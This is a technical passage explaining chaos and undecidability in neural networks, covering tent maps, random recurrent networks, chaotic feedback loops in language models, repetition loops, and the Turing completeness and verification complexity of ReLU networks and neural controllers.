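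The exponent measures how fast an error grows, but not how large it can get. With gain 1.1 the tent map is still chaotic, with an exponent of about 0.095, but every run that starts strictly between 0 and 1 eventually stays between 0.495 and 0.55. A constant forecast of 0.52 is off by at most 0.03 from then on, which may be accurate enough.

### When the computer's run is not the ideal one

A computer can't store most starting values exactly, and for the tent map with gain 2 this has a drastic effect. From 0.7, the exact run goes to 0.6 and 0.8 and then alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 for ever. A program that uses ordinary 64-bit numbers gives the same values to many decimal places for about 40 steps, and then this happens:

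| Step | Exact value | Computer's value |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 51 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 52 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 53 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 54 | 0.8 | 0 |

The program rounds only the starting value, replacing 0.7 with the nearest number that has 53 significant binary digits. Each step then removes one of these digits, as in the eight-bit stack of tent maps, until none remain. The simulated network therefore ends at 0 from every start, usually after about fifty to sixty steps, although the ideal network is chaotic from almost every start.

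This collapse happens only with gain 2. With gain 1.9, each multiplication needs rounding, which supplies new digits, and the computed values go a very long time without repeating. They must repeat eventually, since a computer has only finitely many states. Minai and Levy point out in *Predicting Complex Behavior in Sparse Asymmetric Networks* that such a system can't be truly chaotic, but it can take so long to repeat that its behaviour is "effectively aperiodic".

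### Large random networks

In 1988 the physicists Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers found that large random networks switch from quiet to chaotic at a definite weight scale. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, describe the model, in which N units change continuously:

rate of change of h_i = −h_i + J_i1·tanh(h_1) + J_i2·tanh(h_2) + …

The weights J are independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation g/√N. Dividing by √N keeps a unit's total input about the same size however many units there are, so g alone sets the weight scale.

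The critical value is g = 1. When h is small, tanh(h) is nearly equal to h, so the rule is approximately linear. In a large network, the fastest-growing pattern of small activity grows at the rate g − 1. If g is below 1, this rate is negative and all activity dies out. If g is above 1, some patterns grow until the flat ends of tanh limit them, and the activity becomes chaotic. The transition is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many units.

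Mean-field theory predicts the statistics of this activity without using the individual weights:

1. A unit's input is a sum of very many terms with independent random weights, so treat it as a Gaussian random signal with mean 0.
2. Such a signal is fully described by its autocorrelation, which measures how its value at one time is related to its value some time later. Here this equals g² times the average, over all units, of tanh(h) at the first time multiplied by tanh(h) at the second.
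3. Feed a signal with an assumed autocorrelation into a single unit and calculate what the unit does.
4. Find the autocorrelation for which the unit's calculated behaviour reproduces the signal assumed in step 3.

For g slightly above 1, the solution gives a variance of about g − 1, fluctuations that last about √3/(g − 1) units of time, and a Lyapunov exponent of about (g − 1)²/2. At g = 1.1, these values are 0.1, 17 and 0.005. An error of one millionth would take about 2,300 units of time to reach 0.1, more than a hundred times as long as a typical fluctuation, so a barely chaotic network can be forecast fairly far ahead. The exponent rises as g increases, eventually in proportion to the logarithm of g.

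The theory predicts the same statistics for every large network with the same g. It can't predict the seventh unit's activity at time 5,000, because that depends on the particular weights and starting state. Its predictions are coarser than those made by passing a distribution through a feed-forward network with known weights, but they require only one number, g.

The original paper gave only the main steps of the calculation. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) gives the rest, and Crisanti confirmed that the original calculations were largely the same. In *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (2018), Crisanti and Sompolinsky derived general conditions for a mean-field solution to be stable, which earlier methods could not provide. Their approach also allows corrections for networks of finite size.

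The number of active units can be forecast in a similar way in networks of on/off units. In the networks of Minai and Levy, each unit receives connections from a random fraction p of the others, and inhibition grows with the number of active units. A unit switches on if at least a fraction α of the active units feed into it. If α equals p, about half the units switch on, since p is the fraction that feeds into an average unit. For other values, a formula gives the expected number of active units from the number one step earlier, and the actual number varies randomly around it by about √n in a network of n units. In 120-unit networks, the number of active units stayed within the predicted range, even when the pattern of active units never visibly repeated.

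### How many directions expand

The largest exponent sets the forecast horizon, but a network of N units has N exponents, one for each independent direction in which its state can deviate. Engelken and colleagues calculated all of them for the random networks. They tracked N small perpendicular deviations, multiplied them at each step by the table of the network's slopes, and regularly made them perpendicular again. Otherwise, all the deviations would turn towards the fastest-growing direction. Each exponent is the average logarithmic growth rate of one deviation.

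The Lyapunov exponents had the same distribution in networks of different sizes. A network with twice as many units therefore has about twice as many expanding directions, while its largest exponent hardly changes. The forecast horizon stays about the same, but extending a forecast by a given time takes twice as much information. The sum of the positive exponents, which measures the information needed per unit of time, grew in proportion to the number of units over a hundredfold range of sizes.

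The exponents also give an estimate of the attractor's dimension, which measures how much of the space of possible states the activity fills. The estimate is the number of exponents, added from the largest down, that it takes for the sum to fall to zero, counting only a fraction of the last one. As g varied, the estimate stayed below 10 percent of N. Pairs of units have almost uncorrelated activity, so comparing units two at a time would not reveal how strongly the network as a whole restricts them. Input that varies over time can drastically reduce both the dimension and the sum of positive exponents.

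### A language model that reads its own average prediction

Trained networks can be chaotic too. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a feedback loop in language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and normally a program picks one token and adds it to the text. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Instead of picking one token, the program in this loop averages all the embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and feeds the average back as the next input. Soft Thinking, a recent method for making models reason, does something similar.

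The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the previous one. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model Jones examined most closely, the loop is therefore a deterministic rule that turns one list of 896 numbers into the next. Two settings change the rule. The temperature T divides the model's token scores before they become probabilities, so a low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. Steering adds a fixed vector, at an adjustable strength, to the model's internal state at a middle layer. The main steering vector was the average difference between the model's states for eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones.

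At some settings the loop settles into a cycle and the most probable tokens repeat, as in "is it is it". At others it is chaotic. Jones labelled a run chaotic if its exponent was above 0.001 per step and it had no cycle of up to 32 steps. On a fine grid of temperatures and steering strengths, 30 percent of the settings were chaotic by this test. Of 192 chaotic settings picked at random, 143 did not settle into a cycle within 100,000 steps. The other 49 did, so the label doesn't prove that a run will stay chaotic.

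The steering vector's philosophical content contributed little to the chaos. On a wider grid, random vectors of the same length made 7.6 to 12.5 percent of the settings chaotic, compared with 6.8 percent for the philosophical one. Eleven of fourteen models were chaotic at some temperatures without any steering. Large size didn't prevent chaos either, as Llama-3.3-70B was chaotic at 20.8 percent of the settings in one scan.

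### Why chaos appears at middling temperatures

One step of the loop multiplies a small difference by three factors: 1/T, the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities, and the slopes of the transformer. The covariance is large when several tokens with different embeddings compete, because a small change in their scores then shifts their average embedding far. At high temperatures 1/T is small, and Jones proves that the loop contracts above some temperature. At low temperatures one token usually takes almost all the probability, and the covariance then shrinks faster than 1/T grows. In four long scans without steering, chaos occurred only between temperatures of about 0.63 and 1.9.

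The proof's bound is far too loose to locate that range because it assumes the worst possible stretching at every step. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it guarantees contraction only above a threshold temperature of at least 2,700. Running the loop works better. In 23 of 24 test cases, about twenty steps of a recorded run were enough to tell whether the long-run exponent was positive, though this measures the behaviour rather than predicting it from the weights.

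Without the transformer, the averaged embedding would go straight to the output scores. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, this simpler loop would have an energy that falls at every step, as in a Hopfield network, so it couldn't cycle or become chaotic.

### Forecasts that chaos does not prevent

Some features of the loop follow simple laws even next to chaos. At a steering strength of about 0.0628, the stable cycle "is it" meets an unstable cycle and both disappear. Just beyond that point, the state still moves very slowly when it passes the place where they were. Let v be its position along the slow direction. Every two steps,

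next v = v + |a|ε + |b|v²

where ε is how far the steering strength has gone past the critical value. The constants a and b come from the model's derivatives, without any fitting. At v = 0 the state advances by only |a|ε, so the passage takes longer the closer ε is to zero. For ε = 0.00001 the formula predicts 71 rounds of two steps, and the model took 71. For ε = 0.000003, both numbers were 144.

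Jones then located four other points where cycles vanish and wrote down 48 forecasts before running the test passages. Forty-two were right to within one round. The other six all concerned the same six-step cycle, and those passages were 3.1 to 5.2 percent shorter than forecast. The total slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because there were two ways to turn the formula into a forecast, and Jones made this one the main forecast only after it had been right in all of the first 24 tests. In the next 24 it was right 18 times, which did not meet the criterion set in advance.

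These tests started the model at chosen points in the slow region. When the loop ran freely, it entered the region at various places, and forecasts from those entry points were typically off by 4 to 8 percent, but by up to 71 percent for single passages.

Another law describes how cycles turn into chaos. As the steering strength changed, the language model's three-step cycle doubled to six steps, then twelve, and so on up to 1,536. The intervals between doublings shrank, and the ratio of successive intervals approached a limit. In the 1970s the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found that this limit is about 4.6692 for a broad class of smooth maps whose graph has a single hump. The last ratio in the language model was 4.6688.

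Surprisingly, laws for one changing number also fit a list of 896 numbers, probably because only one direction expands. At one chaotic setting, the two largest exponents were 0.274 and −1.052, which gives an attractor dimension of 1 + 0.274/1.052, or about 1.26. But in the random networks, the number of expanding directions grows with the size of the network.

One expanding direction is still enough to limit forecasts. In the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at the largest exponents found without steering, an error of one millionth grows to full size within about 15 to 50 steps. So even someone who completely understood what the model computes in one step could not predict a long run without knowing the state to a great many digits.

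Repeated corrections can overcome this limit. Jones ran two copies of the loop and replaced each one's output with a mixture of both. If c is the other copy's share of the mixture, mixing multiplies the difference between the copies by 1 − 2c at each step. The difference should therefore shrink on average once c exceeds (1 − e^(−λ))/2, where λ is the loop's Lyapunov exponent. For λ = 0.437, that is about 18 percent. The measured growth rates were within 0.051 per step of the predicted ones, but whether the copies synchronised was less predictable. At one setting they synchronised at the predicted share, while at another they still suddenly diverged at shares well above it.

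The chaos also doesn't always show in the printed text. On one line of settings, 182 runs were chaotic, and in 65 of them the most probable token repeated in an exact cycle for all 2,000 recorded steps. In the clearest case, the most probable token at one position in the text never changed, but its probability varied irregularly between 0.235 and 0.254. Like the coarse-grained cellular automata of the first section, this loop has a predictable aspect, which here is the text.

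### Proving that a cycle exists

Finding a cycle with a computer doesn't prove that the exact map has one, as the tent map's fall to 0 shows. Jones proved that three cycles of Qwen2.5-0.5B exist by using interval arithmetic, which calculates with guaranteed ranges, as interval bound propagation does. For an eight-step cycle, the program placed a box of half-width 2⁻⁶⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁹³, around each of the eight states. It then computed ranges for the whole transformer's outputs and slopes over these boxes. The ranges prove that exactly one such cycle passes through the boxes and that it attracts nearby states.

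A second proof shows that an attracting two-step cycle and an attracting three-step cycle both exist at the same temperature and steering strength. Where the loop ends up can therefore depend on where it starts. The proof covers only starts within about 10⁻²⁰⁵ of the two-step cycle and 10⁻²¹¹ of the three-step cycle. Jones has not proved which cycle the loop reaches from its usual start, or that any of the chaotic runs stays chaotic for ever.

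These results are all for a fixed prompt and a window of one averaged token, and most of the detailed work was on the smallest model. A longer window seems to make chaos more common. When Qwen2.5-7B was given its last 8 or 16 averages, it was chaotic at more than four in five of the temperatures tested, compared with one in three when it was given only the last one. Jones found no chaos in the looped transformer Huginn, which feeds back its internal state without averaging over tokens.

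### When the same program gives different text

Graphics processors handle several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which they add numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which a chaotic loop amplifies. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the smallest model twice from the same starts, in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. The text eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. When Jones also kept the layout the same, all the repeated runs were identical to the last bit.

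The horizon formula roughly predicted when the chaotic runs would separate. At an exponent of 0.3 per step, for example, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 107 steps to grow to 1 percent. The results were similar in the three larger models tested, where all 68 chaotic loops separated, compared with one of 68 periodic ones.

Language models usually run at much lower precision, where the contrast disappears. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, almost all the runs separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones. An attracting cycle shrinks the difference between two runs only if that difference is small enough to begin with.

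Rounding can also change a model's final answers. Jones gave school mathematics problems to three reasoning models and changed only the batch layout. This altered 14.5 to 28.9 percent of their answers with Soft Thinking and 10.2 to 21.5 percent with ordinary sampled text. Nearly all the changes came from problems where a model had used up its allowed steps. When it finished within the limits in both layouts, only 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers changed, and none of 477 ordinary ones. In practice, if a model has enough steps to finish, its answer is usually reproducible even if its reasoning text is not.

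### Ordinary text generation

In ordinary generation, unlike in Jones's loop, the program adds one definite token at each step and the text keeps growing. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to the embeddings of a prompt and let the model reason deterministically from each version. The runs separated in sudden jumps, with quieter stretches in between. Such jumps are expected when a program always picks the most probable token, because a small difference doesn't alter the text until two tokens are almost tied, and then a different choice affects everything that follows. A single average rate of separation may not describe this behaviour well, and Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, lists the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation as unmeasured.

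A more precise theory exists for repetition loops, in which a model writes the same phrase again and again. Farid had the small models GPT-2 and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts by always choosing the most probable token. Each model ended in a loop on 37 of them. If tokens are instead picked at random according to their probabilities, the model can leave the loop by chance. Temperature controls how random this choice is, whereas in Jones's loop it changed a deterministic rule.

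The chance of leaving the loop follows from how scores become probabilities. At temperature T, a token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T). If the loop's next token scores Δ higher than the second-highest token, the second is e^(−Δ/T) times as likely. At low temperatures, this is approximately the chance of leaving the loop at that step. In chemistry, this formula is known as the Arrhenius law, which describes how often heat carries molecules over an energy barrier.

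As long as the model stays in the loop, its text and scores are known in advance, so one run without randomness gives the exact probability of staying in the loop at every temperature. Farid checked these probabilities against random samples and found differences of at most 0.07, within the expected sampling error.

The gap grows as the loop repeats. The table gives the median smallest gap in GPT-2's loops, along with the chance of leaving at that step if there is only one competitor:

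| Repetition | Gap | Chance of leaving at T = 0.5 | Chance of leaving at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 33% | 41% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 0.07% | 2.6% |

Whether the model eventually leaves a loop depends on how the gap grows. If the gap increased by a fixed amount with every repetition, the chance of leaving would shrink so fast that the model might never leave, at any temperature. If the gap levels off, the model is certain to leave eventually, though this may take an extremely long time. In most of the loops the gap levelled off, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M.

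The temperature at which half the loops survive therefore depends on how long the model writes. For GPT-2, it fell from 0.67 when loops had to last one more repetition to 0.40 when they had to last 1,024 more. Among the Pythia models, the temperature for 16 repetitions rose with size, from 0.43 at 70 million parameters to 0.64 at one billion. Nobody has measured it for much larger models.

A common sampling method called top-p can make it impossible for the program to stop repeating itself. It keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, and discards the rest. Once the repeated token alone has a probability of at least p, the program has no other token to choose.

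Forecasting escapes hasn't yet made it possible to prevent repetition. Farid raised GPT-2's temperature whenever a loop appeared, which cut the share of looping texts at T = 0.3 from 68 to 6 percent. But 94 percent of the texts were still repetitive, because the repeated phrases remained in the model's context.

The escape law also applies only to exact loops. When the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B worked on 18 mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.2, it never looped exactly. It kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and on 13 of the problems it ran out of tokens. It is still unknown whether escapes from this kind of repetition follow a similar law.

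## Networks that can run any program: questions no method can settle

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody can measure a starting state perfectly. Someone who knows the exact start can still find the network's state at step five million by running it. But every run has to stop somewhere, and some questions concern every future step, such as whether a certain unit will ever switch on. For some recurrent networks, no general method can answer such questions, even given every weight and the exact start, because these networks can run any computer program.

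### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary computer, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol such as 0 or 1, and a head positioned over one cell. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. At each step, a fixed table determines from the state and the symbol under the head what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. The machine halts when it enters a special final state. A Turing machine can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when that machine's table is written on the universal machine's tape.

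Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If there were such a procedure, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then runs for ever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

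### A tape inside one number

A network with a fixed number of on/off units can't imitate every Turing machine, because n units have only 2ⁿ states and a tape can hold any amount of information. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) credits Kleene and Minsky with showing that such networks are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states and no tape. We can find out whether one of these networks ever reaches a given state by running it until a state repeats, which takes at most 2ⁿ steps.

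Continuous units can store more, because a single number can have any number of digits. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, used this to design a universal network with fewer than 100,000 units, though it was exponentially slower than the machine it imitated. A year later, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, gave a fast version. Its units clip their input to the range from 0 to 1, which two ReLU units can also do:

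clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

Siegelmann and Sontag stored a tape of zeros and ones as the base-4 digits of a number q, using the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. If the first symbol is 0, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, q lies between 3/4 and 1. No tape gives a number between 1/2 and 3/4, so a unit's output can rise continuously from 0 to 1 across that gap and still be exactly 0 or 1 for every tape. Binary digits would leave no such gap. Two different tapes could also give the same number, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are equal in binary, just as 0.4999… and 0.5 are in decimal. Reading the first binary digit would require a jump at 1/2, which a network of continuous units can't make.

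All the operations on the tape are then simple formulas, where s is the symbol in question:

- read the first symbol: clip(4q − 2)
- remove the first symbol: 4q − 2s − 1
- put a symbol in front: q/4 + s/2 + 1/4
- test for an empty tape: clip(4q), which is 0 if the tape is empty and 1 otherwise

The network needs two such numbers. One stores the tape from the head rightwards, and the other stores the tape to its left, starting with the nearest cell. When the head moves right, the network removes a symbol from the first number and adds a symbol to the second.

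As an example, take a machine that replaces each 0 with 1 and each 1 with 0, moves right, and halts at the end of the tape. The tape 1, 1, 0 becomes the digits 3, 3, 1, so the first number is 3/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 61/64:

| Moves made | Right part, q | 4q − 2 | Symbol read | Left part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61/64 | 1.81 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 13/16 | 1.25 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1 | 0 | 5/16 |
| 3 | 0 | | none left | 53/64 |

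The final left part, 53/64, has the digits 3, 1, 1. These stand for 1, 0, 0, counting leftwards from the head, so the tape now contains 0, 0, 1.

The remaining difficulty is that the network must remove a symbol only when the machine's table requires it. Multiplying by a control signal would achieve this, but units can only add weighted inputs. An earlier design by Jordan Pollack did use multiplication, and Pollack conjectured that it was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that it isn't. Let c be 1 if the network should remove a symbol and 0 if it should leave the tape alone:

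next q = clip(4q − 2s + 3c − 4) + clip(q − c)

If c is 1, the first term is 4q − 2s − 1, which removes the symbol, and the second term is 0. If c is 0, the first term is 0 because 4q is less than 4, and the second is q. In each case, a large negative input sets the unneeded term to 0.

The machine's table is finite, so a fixed number of further units can implement it. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal network, which takes about four steps for each step of the machine. Piotr Indyk reduced this to 25 units in 1995.

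### What follows from the halting problem

No procedure can always decide whether a recurrent network reaches a given target. If one existed, we could find out whether any program halts by building a network that imitates the program and using the procedure to decide whether the network ever enters the halting state. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Siegelmann and Sontag show that two questions are undecidable: whether a given unit ever takes the value 0, and whether a network ever reaches a fixed point from a given start. Symmetric weights guarantee that a Hopfield network settles, and contraction guarantees convergence, but any condition that we can always check must either miss some pairs of network and start that settle or include some that don't.

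Some cases can still be settled. If a network reaches the target, running it for long enough will show this. If it never does, we may be able to prove that, for example with an energy function that rules the target out.

### A block with four units per layer

Bournez and colleagues proved that even a very narrow network is enough to cause this problem. Their network is a feed-forward block of ReLU units with at most four units in any layer. It takes four numbers between 0 and 1 as input and produces four more, which repeatedly become the next input. For every Turing machine there is such a block that imitates it, and the number of layers depends only on the machine's table, not on the length of the tape or the running time. If the machine is universal, a single block with fixed weights can run every program, because the program is part of the starting state.

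The first of the four numbers holds the left part of the tape. The second holds the right part, with a few extra digits in front for the machine's internal state, so the state doesn't need a fifth number. The third is scratch space. These three numbers are enough to imitate the machine, and the fourth makes the result apply to verification.

Verification questions allow any start in a convex region, such as a box, and almost no point in a box is a valid code for a tape. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, and neither 0 nor 2 is an allowed digit. From such a start, the block's behaviour is unrelated to the machine's. The block might still reach the target, which would make the answer yes even though the program never halts.

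Bournez and colleagues prove that the first layers can't turn every start into a valid code unless they turn all starts into the same code. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, and between any two valid codes there is a gap that contains no codes. A continuous function that produces values on both sides of the gap must also produce values inside it.

Their block therefore doesn't repair invalid codes but flags them. Before each imitated step, it calculates an error from the next digit on each side of the head. With z = 4q,

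error = ReLU(1 − z) + ReLU(1/2 − |z − 5/2|)

This error is zero if the first digit is 1 or 3 and positive if it is 0 or 2, except at boundary values that can also be written with an allowed digit. The fourth number starts at 0 and at each step becomes the largest of its old value and the new errors, so it never decreases, and the target requires it to be 0. If q starts at 1/8, z is 1/2 and the error is 1/2, so the fourth number immediately becomes 1/2 and the run can never reach the target. If q starts at 1/3, which is 0.111… in base 4, the error is always zero.

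No finite ReLU network could check infinitely many digits in one pass, but it doesn't have to here, because the imitation brings the digits to the front one at a time. A wrong digit that the machine never reads remains undetected, but it doesn't affect what the machine does.

### Difficulty by time limit

The block lets Bournez and colleagues translate questions about programs into questions about networks. They ask whether some start in a given box leads into a target box within T steps. The difficulty depends on how the question states T:

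| Time limit T | Difficulty | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| In unary (1,000 is a row of 1,000 strokes) | NP-complete | no harder, in this sense, than checking one pass of a feed-forward network |
| In binary (1,000 is 1111101000) | NEXP-complete | provably no polynomial-time method |
| No limit | undecidable | no method that always works |

Complexity theory measures computing time against the length of the question, so it matters whether the step limit is written in unary or binary. With a unary limit, the question is about as long as the unrolled network. But with a binary limit, a one-line question can concern 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and unrolling would need more than 10³⁰ copies of the block. NEXP is the class of questions whose yes answers have evidence that can be checked in exponential time. Its hardest members have no polynomial-time method, and unlike the lower bounds that depend on the Exponential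 Time Hypothesis, this result rests on no unproved assumption.

Knowing the exact starting state makes the question only a little easier. For a Turing machine with a fixed input and a time limit written in binary, the question is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and this carries over to the network because it can imitate the machine. With exact fractions, the shortcut for the tent map at gain 2 reaches step 2¹⁰⁰ in about a hundred multiplications, but no comparable shortcut can work for all blocks of width four. Without a time limit, the question is undecidable even for a single, exactly known start.

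Asking for an approximate answer doesn't help either. Bournez and colleagues consider the lowest output the network produces from any allowed start within the time limit. Calculating this output to within any error smaller than 1/4 is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable, depending on the time limit in the same way as before.

All three cases use a width of four. In this classification, only running a ReLU network for more steps makes the question harder; widening it further does not. Verification takes polynomial time for networks with one unit per layer, and its difficulty is unknown for two. So a designer who wants a checkable network gains more from limiting how long it runs than from making it narrow.

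The same three levels apply to neural ODEs, networks that specify a rate of change instead of a next state, if a computer simulates them in fixed time steps. Five variables are enough for this result. It is an open question whether the continuous motion of these networks can itself imitate a Turing machine.

### Neural networks that steer something

Engineers often use a feed-forward network as the controller for a machine, called the plant. The controller takes the plant's state as input and outputs a command. The plant then moves to a new state, which becomes the controller's next input. The network has no loops of its own, but it forms one with the plant. The safety question is whether this combined system can ever get from an allowed starting state to a dangerous one.

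Researchers already knew that the reachability problem is undecidable for complicated plants, even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann show in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) that it stays undecidable for the simplest possible plant, which takes the controller's output as its new state. They use a two-counter machine, which has a list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it unless it is already 0, or jump to another instruction if a counter is 0. These machines can imitate every Turing machine, so their halting problem is undecidable too.

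The controller handles three numbers: the current line p and the counters c₁ and c₂. To see how ReLU units can carry out the instructions, let

a = ReLU(1 − |p − 7|)

For whole numbers, a is 1 if the machine is at line 7 and 0 otherwise. If line 7 adds 1 to the first counter, the rule is next c₁ = c₁ + a. If it subtracts 1, the rule is next c₁ = ReLU(c₁ − a). If it jumps when the counter is 0, the network can use ReLU(a − c₁), which is 1 only if the machine is at line 7 and c₁ is 0. Schilling and Zimmermann use one such group of units for each instruction. The groups run in parallel, and only the group for the current line changes anything. Their controller has six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the system starts at (0, 0, 0). With more inputs and outputs, one wide hidden layer is enough.

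For many plants, a program can eventually detect that a system can become dangerous, but it may run forever without confirming that a safe system is safe, which is what the engineer wants to confirm. From a box of starting states, a ReLU controller and a plant with a few linear modes of operation can reach only finitely many flat-sided regions in one step. The program calculates these regions step by step and checks whether any of them touches the dangerous set. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that this works for a broad class of plants, including simple models of adaptive cruise control.

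### Undecidability without chaos

Chaos concerns imperfect knowledge of the start. Undecidability can remain when the knowledge is perfect. Neither implies the other.

The tent map with gain 2 is chaotic, but if the starting value is rational, we can decide whether the sequence of values ever enters a given interval. If the starting value is a multiple of 1/10, all later values are too, because the map only doubles numbers and subtracts them from 2. Only eleven such values lie between 0 and 1, so the sequence soon repeats and we can check all of it. For example, the sequence starting at 0.7 never exceeds 0.8. This argument fails for a gain such as 1.5, because the denominators keep growing.

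Bollig gives a network with the opposite combination, although he presents it for a different purpose. It reads a string of symbols and then accepts or rejects it, as a spam filter might. Each unit holds the probability that an imaginary machine with random transitions is in a certain state, and each symbol redistributes these probabilities. If two copies start with different probabilities and read the same string, the total difference between their units never grows, so the network is not chaotic. Yet Bollig proves that it is undecidable whether such a network accepts at least one string. We can run the network on any given string, but there are infinitely many strings to try.

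Long-run averages can get around the unpredictability of chaos, but not undecidability. For the tent map with gain 2 and a random start, the long-run average is exactly 1/2, even though single runs are hard to forecast. But a network that imitates a program can include a unit that stays at 0 until the program halts and at 1 afterwards. The long-run average of that unit is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't, so no general method can calculate it.

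### Finite precision

The usual objection is that real networks don't have numbers of unlimited length. In base 4, each tape symbol takes two binary digits, so a 64-bit floating-point number, which has 53 significant binary digits, can hold about 26 symbols. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds that the construction needs unlimited running time, whereas recurrent networks in ordinary use take one step per input symbol. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that threshold networks with finite precision and a fixed amount of computing per symbol can recognise only the languages that finite automata can. If we drop both limits, recurrent networks can compute anything a Turing machine can.

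The weights in the construction are simple fractions, and only the state needs more digits as the network runs. Siegelmann and Sontag show that networks with arbitrary real weights could compute more than a Turing machine, but such a weight could contain an infinite table of answers, and nobody could build or measure a weight like that.

The controller of Schilling and Zimmermann uses no fractions. A ReLU unit has no upper limit on its output, so a counter can grow for ever. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports that recurrent networks with whole-number weights are equivalent to finite automata, but that result applies to units with a limited output range, which leaves only the values 0 and 1. Undecidability therefore requires unlimited memory, in whatever form. In practice, using whole numbers doesn't avoid the limits of finite precision. To imitate a tape, a two-counter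 machine has to encode it in an exponent, and a tape of a few symbols already produces numbers too large for 64 bits.

Every network on a real computer therefore has finitely many states, so running it until a state repeats decides reachability. But this may take far too long. Four 32-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ combinations, about 3 × 10³⁸, and going through them at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Programmers don't generally check software by listing a laptop's states, although there are finitely many of those too. The objection is correct in principle, but the method is practical only for very small state spaces.

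With finite precision, each number has a fixed number of digits, so a network can get more memory only from more units. The number of possible states then grows exponentially with the width of the state, which makes a narrow network easier to check than a wide one.

### Noise

Noise is a more serious objection to the base-4 construction. Removing a symbol multiplies any error in the number by four, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after five removals. The network can't round the number back to the nearest valid code, because codes can be arbitrarily close together. The codes for two tapes that agree on their first ten symbols differ by less than one millionth.

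Ordinary computers protect their memory by storing each bit separately, with a wide gap between 0 and 1. A network can do this too, but a longer tape needs more units. Whole-number counters also have gaps between their values, but a fixed ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it can't round noisy values to the nearest whole number over an unlimited range.

Some of the difficulty remains when the question allows a tolerance. Bournez and colleagues extend their NP-completeness result for smooth units to repeated blocks with a time limit written in unary. With a limit written in binary, their argument would need exponentially long numbers to control the errors, and the difficulty is unknown. Their result doesn't cover noise at every step, which is different from a tolerance in the question. So the evidence that noisy networks are hard to predict supports only the lowest of the three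 levels of difficulty.

### Trained networks

The designers of these networks chose each weight so that the network would imitate a program, instead of training the networks. Bournez and colleagues say that their worst-case analysis doesn't explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

Their construction depends on enlarging small differences, which a contracting network can't do. Suppose such a network has a constant input and we know its contraction factor. All its runs approach the same fixed point. If this point lies inside the target, every run eventually reaches the target. If it lies outside, we can calculate a step after which every run is too close to the fixed point to reach the target, so we only need to check the earlier steps. The argument fails only if the fixed point is exactly on the target's edge.

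Bournez and colleagues expect that a network avoids the two upper levels as long as it never enlarges differences, even if it doesn't shrink them, but they haven't proved this. Their networks receive no input after the start. Bollig's example suggests that this condition is not enough for networks that read strings of any length.

The theorems rule out a verifier that handles every recurrent network. Bollig concludes that researchers need to find suitable restrictions or simplifications. A verifier can be reliable for networks that contract or run for a limited time, or it can sometimes fail to give an answer.

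### Language models that write out their steps

A transformer that answers immediately passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If it writes intermediate steps first, it reads each token it has written before choosing the next, so its output feeds back into its input. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers can solve more kinds of problems as the number of these steps grows. Bournez and colleagues see their result as the same trade-off taken to its limit in a different kind of network.

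The model can use its text as the tape. Tokens are separate symbols, so the model doesn't have to store information in the distant digits of one number, and a small rounding error has no lasting effect unless it changes which token the program picks. The objections about precision and noise are therefore weaker here than for the base-4 network. Memory is instead limited by how much text the model can read.

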